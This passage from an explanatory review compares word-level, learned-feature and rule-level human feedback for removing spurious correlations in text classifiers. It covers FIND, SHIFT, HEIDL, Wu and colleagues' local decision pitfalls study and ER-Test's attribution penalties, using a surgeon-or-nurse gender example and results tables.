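| "She performs heart surgery" | Surgeon | 2.5 | 0.5 | Nurse |
| "He performs heart surgery" | Surgeon | 0 | −2.0 | Surgeon |

At the word level, a person reads one biography in which "she" and "nursing" are highlighted, and marks "she" as irrelevant. If the developers delete both "she" and "he" from all texts and retrain, the model can keep a weight of 1.5 on "nursing" and subtract 0.75 from each score, which classifies all four texts correctly. If they delete only "she", the new model could learn to treat "he" as a sign of a surgeon. Either way, "her", "husband" and the name of a women's college remain in the texts until someone marks them.

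In FIND, the person sees the whole phrase in a word cloud and says which occupation it fits. "Nurse" is a reasonable answer, so the feature stays. Refitting cannot repair the model, because the filter's value is higher for the female surgeon (2.5) than for the male nurse (1.5). Any weight and constant that classify those two correctly would misclassify the female nurse. If the person rejects the feature, the model also loses the evidence about nursing, and it gives all four texts the same answer unless other features distinguish them.

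A sparse autoencoder might represent "she" and "nursing" as separate features. A person using SHIFT could then disable the pronoun feature and keep the occupation feature. Some gender information could remain in features the person didn't see, or in the part of the activation the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

With replacement rules, the person could accept "she" → "he" if asked whether it preserves the occupation. The developers could then add a copy of every biography with the pronouns swapped in both directions and retrain the whole network. Unlike FIND's refit, this retraining can change the filter. Pronouns no longer predict the occupation in the expanded data, but the copies still mention husbands and women's colleges.

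A system like HEIDL might instead show a rule that if the subject is "she" and the object contains "nursing", the answer is "nurse". The person can drop the condition about "she" and keep the rest. The edited rule also covers male nurses, but it would mislabel a surgeon who teaches nursing students.

### The three levels side by side

| | Words | Learned features | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | A word in one text, or a list of words for all texts | A quantity in the network, seen through the texts that activate it | A replacement or an if-then statement |
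| Number of judgements | 300 highlighted words over three rounds of word deletion | 300 answers for a FIND network; 67 features for SHIFT on Pythia | 20 replacement rules per expert and task; 188 rules to choose from in HEIDL |
| Reach beyond the examples seen | Deletion covers every occurrence of the word, but no synonyms | Everything that activates the feature, including phrases nobody saw | Every text that meets the rule's conditions |
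| Context | Deletion ignores it; some penalties preserve part of it | Phrases of up to four words in FIND; possibly the whole text in a language model | The conditions can state it |
| Mixed signals | People can mark one word in a phrase and leave the others | People must keep or disable the whole feature | People can edit one condition, if the system allows it |
| Access to the model | Predictions are enough for deletion and added copies; penalties need gradients or similar scores | Activations and weights | Predictions are enough for replacement rules; HEIDL's rules are the model |
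| Adding knowledge | Possible, by raising the scores of relevant words | Not possible in FIND or SHIFT, which only remove features | Possible, by writing or editing rules |

The judgement counts cover different kinds of work. Deciding whether "Posting" matters to a discussion of atheism takes a moment, but judging a word cloud means finding a common theme in many phrases. Ten people judged each of FIND's clouds, while one worker marked the words in each round of word deletion.

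The last row of the table may matter most for models that have learned too little. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider it easier to confirm or remove what a model has learned than to add something new, which may not appear in the explanation. If no feature in a surgeon-or-nurse classifier responds to surgical terms, disabling features cannot add one, but a person could still write a rule about surgery.

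### Local decision pitfalls

A change that improves a model for the case at hand can make it worse overall, which researchers call a local decision pitfall. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used this idea to argue for FIND, because people using it judge features as parts of the whole model instead of correcting one prediction at a time. They cited *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019), but its results support the argument less than one might expect.

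Wu and colleagues first studied what people base their decisions on. They asked 100 crowd workers whether each of 56 words would help a model judge film reviews, and showed them invented scores for the model with and without the word. The strength of the word's sentiment influenced the answers about three times as much as the scores did.

They then gave real models to 25 people with some training in machine learning. Each person received a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on 400 film reviews using about 6,460 words and short phrases. The person judged the 56 most informative words one at a time. For each word, the screen showed ten short excerpts and the model's F1 score with and without the word, measured on 100 other reviews. If the person called the word irrelevant, the program removed it and retrained the model.

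On average, people removed 28 of the 56 words, and the displayed score supported removing only half of those. F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 development reviews but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 new ones. Wu and colleagues did not find this drop statistically significant (p = 0.230), so the safest reading is that about 17 minutes of work per person brought no benefit. However, the published figures seem inconsistent. An average change of −0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.019 over 25 people would normally give a confidence interval of roughly −0.018 to −0.004, but the paper reports an interval that includes zero.

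The study also did not test whether people can remove a spurious correlation. The training and test reviews came from the same collection, so a spurious word is as helpful in the test as in training. Removing 200 words from the newsgroup classifier helped on web pages from other sources, but Wu and colleagues did not test their classifier on data from other sources.

#### Did showing the wider effect help?

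These participants did see an effect beyond a single text, since the interface showed the score on 100 reviews. The score didn't lead them to better models, partly because they mostly ignored it. They rated its importance at 1.96 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for their own knowledge of the word's sentiment.

They may have been right to do so. With 100 reviews, one changed answer moves accuracy by one percentage point. When the score favoured removing a word, the average difference between the two models was 0.043. One word among thousands is unlikely to matter that much, so most of the difference was probably noise from the small sample and retraining.

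Wu and colleagues suggest giving people a more complete picture of the model before they change anything, but did not test this idea. They also mention more encouraging results from Kulesza and colleagues, whose participants saw explanations and generally improved F1 as they gave more feedback. *Orbit* (2024) describes a tool for designing ranking systems, which aims to avoid local decision pitfalls by showing single examples together with overall results.

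#### Was fixing single predictions worse?

To cover more situations, Wu and colleagues replaced the people with a program and ran 97,200 simulations. They varied the data, the classifier, the amount of training data and how the simulated user chose words. One strategy was to delete words from the whole model, and another was to replace words with longer phrases. A third was to start with the most badly misclassified text and change words until the classifier labeled it correctly.

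They expected fixing single texts to do worst, but found no significant difference between the three strategies. However, the simulation kept or discarded all the changes for a text together, depending on their effect on the development set. A person who corrects one prediction after another without this check might do more damage.

Editing words helped slightly when the program started from 500 texts, made no clear difference with 1,000, and did harm with 5,000. The size of the data set had a much larger effect on the final F1 score than the edits did.

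Feedback on features and feedback on rules can lead to similar mistakes. Choices that looked sensible one at a time increased the measured bias of FIND's abusive-language classifier, and HEIDL's experts approved sets of rules that did worse than the full set. People who judge one part of a model at a time don't learn how the parts work together. Developers can reduce the risk at any level of feedback by testing all the changes together on texts that nobody used when choosing the changes.

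### Marks on single texts or one list for the whole task?

A person can give word-level feedback on single texts or list words that matter throughout a task. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on a language model that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

They added a second term to the usual training error:

L = L_task + λ × (1/n) Σ |r̂ₜ − rₜ|, summed over the n tokens of a text

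Here r̂ₜ is the model's attribution score for token t, and rₜ is 1 if the token is relevant and 0 otherwise. If the scores for "a dull film" are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 and only "dull" is relevant, the sum is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1 and the average is 0.33. Ross and colleagues' penalty only discouraged the model from relying on irrelevant words, but this one also encourages it to rely on relevant words, so it can add knowledge.

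The feedback on single texts came from people who had marked the words that supported each label. For feedback on the whole task, Joshi and colleagues used two existing dictionaries of sentiment words and treated every listed word as relevant wherever it occurred. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. In the last column, the model gets credit only if it correctly labels both a review and the versions of it that were edited to change its meaning.

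| Attribution scores and feedback | Same source | Product reviews | Restaurant reviews | Long film reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 73.9 |
| Gradients, single texts | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 81.5 |
| Gradients, whole task | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 | 83.5 |
| Attention, single texts | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 81.3 |
| Attention, whole task | 94.4 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 94.3 | 83.5 |

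Both kinds of feedback helped on other sources but made little difference on the original one. The dictionaries did about as well as the marks on single texts, which took far more work. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a dictionary contains more general knowledge, while the marks are specific to the training sentences. Their results for edited reviews need some caution because several figures for the dictionaries, including the spread between runs, repeat exactly, possibly because of a copying error.

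The dictionaries did less well on artificial sentences that tested particular abilities, such as handling typos or names. Three of the six versions of the method made fewer mistakes than the model without feedback when they used marks on single texts, but only one did when they used dictionaries.

More marks did not always help. Marks on a random 15% of the training sentences lowered accuracy on long film reviews to 86.2%. Marks on 5% of the sentences, chosen because the model's highest attribution scores in them were low, raised it to 96.5%. The best number of marks remains uncertain because there were three runs and their results differed widely.

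Sentiment is an unusually convenient task for this comparison because good sentiment dictionaries already exist. A developer training a model to tell surgeons from nurses would have to write the word list. The experiment also contained no known shortcut, so it measured overall generalisation rather than whether the model stopped using a particular signal.

It does weaken one argument for feature feedback, because a task-wide list of words also gives feedback that reaches the whole model, as long as someone can name the words.

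#### Was marking words faster than labelling?

Joshi and colleagues also found that crowd workers took 110 seconds to mark the relevant words in a sentence and 141 seconds to label a new sentence. Half an hour of marking, enough for about 16 sentences, improved accuracy on text from other sources about as much as 24 hours of labelling.

This advantage is probably too large to be typical. More than two minutes is a long time to decide whether one sentence about a film is positive, and faster labelling would have produced far more examples for the same money. Half an hour of marking also made almost no difference on the edited reviews (72.2% compared with 71.8%), whereas 48 hours of labelling raised the score to 77.1%.

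### When does each level have the advantage?

Word-level feedback is a sensible first choice when a short list of words covers the spurious signal and those words are irrelevant in every text. Experiments support this, including one that deleted pronouns in the professor-nurse task. The advantage disappears when many proxies remain, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found with 28 occupations. If a word is relevant only in some contexts, the experiments by Kennedy and colleagues support using a penalty instead of deletion.

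Published tests may make word feedback look better than it is in practice. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite the criticism that many of the faults studied are so obvious that simple preprocessing, such as deleting punctuation and names, could remove them. A fault that no list of words can capture would be a better test of feedback on features and rules.

The case for feedback on learned features is strongest when nobody knows what the shortcut is, or when it takes too many forms to list, but this case rests mainly on argument. FIND's workers rejected word clouds of authors' names, but no experiment tested whether they were more likely to find the names than people who read highlighted posts. Experiments do show that disabling features can work even when the training data contain no counterexamples, but not that it works better than deleting words in that situation. Feedback on features is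 at a disadvantage when a feature mixes relevant and irrelevant signals, as FIND's results on abusive language suggest.

Rules have an advantage when a fault depends on a combination of words or when an exact substitution can describe it. Results from retraining with replacement rules support the second point, although the tests used the same rules as the repair. Rules also suit tasks in which people must be able to read how the classifier decides, but HEIDL's experts gave up accuracy for this. Because of how the methods work, people should be able to add missing knowledge more easily through rules than through features, but nobody has shown how much this helps against spurious correlations in text.

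Developers could combine levels, using learned features to discover a shortcut and words or rules to correct it. In SHIFT's professor-nurse task, the ten irrelevant features from the embedding point to particular words. A person could list those words, delete them from the training texts and retrain, then inspect the remaining features for anything the list had missed.
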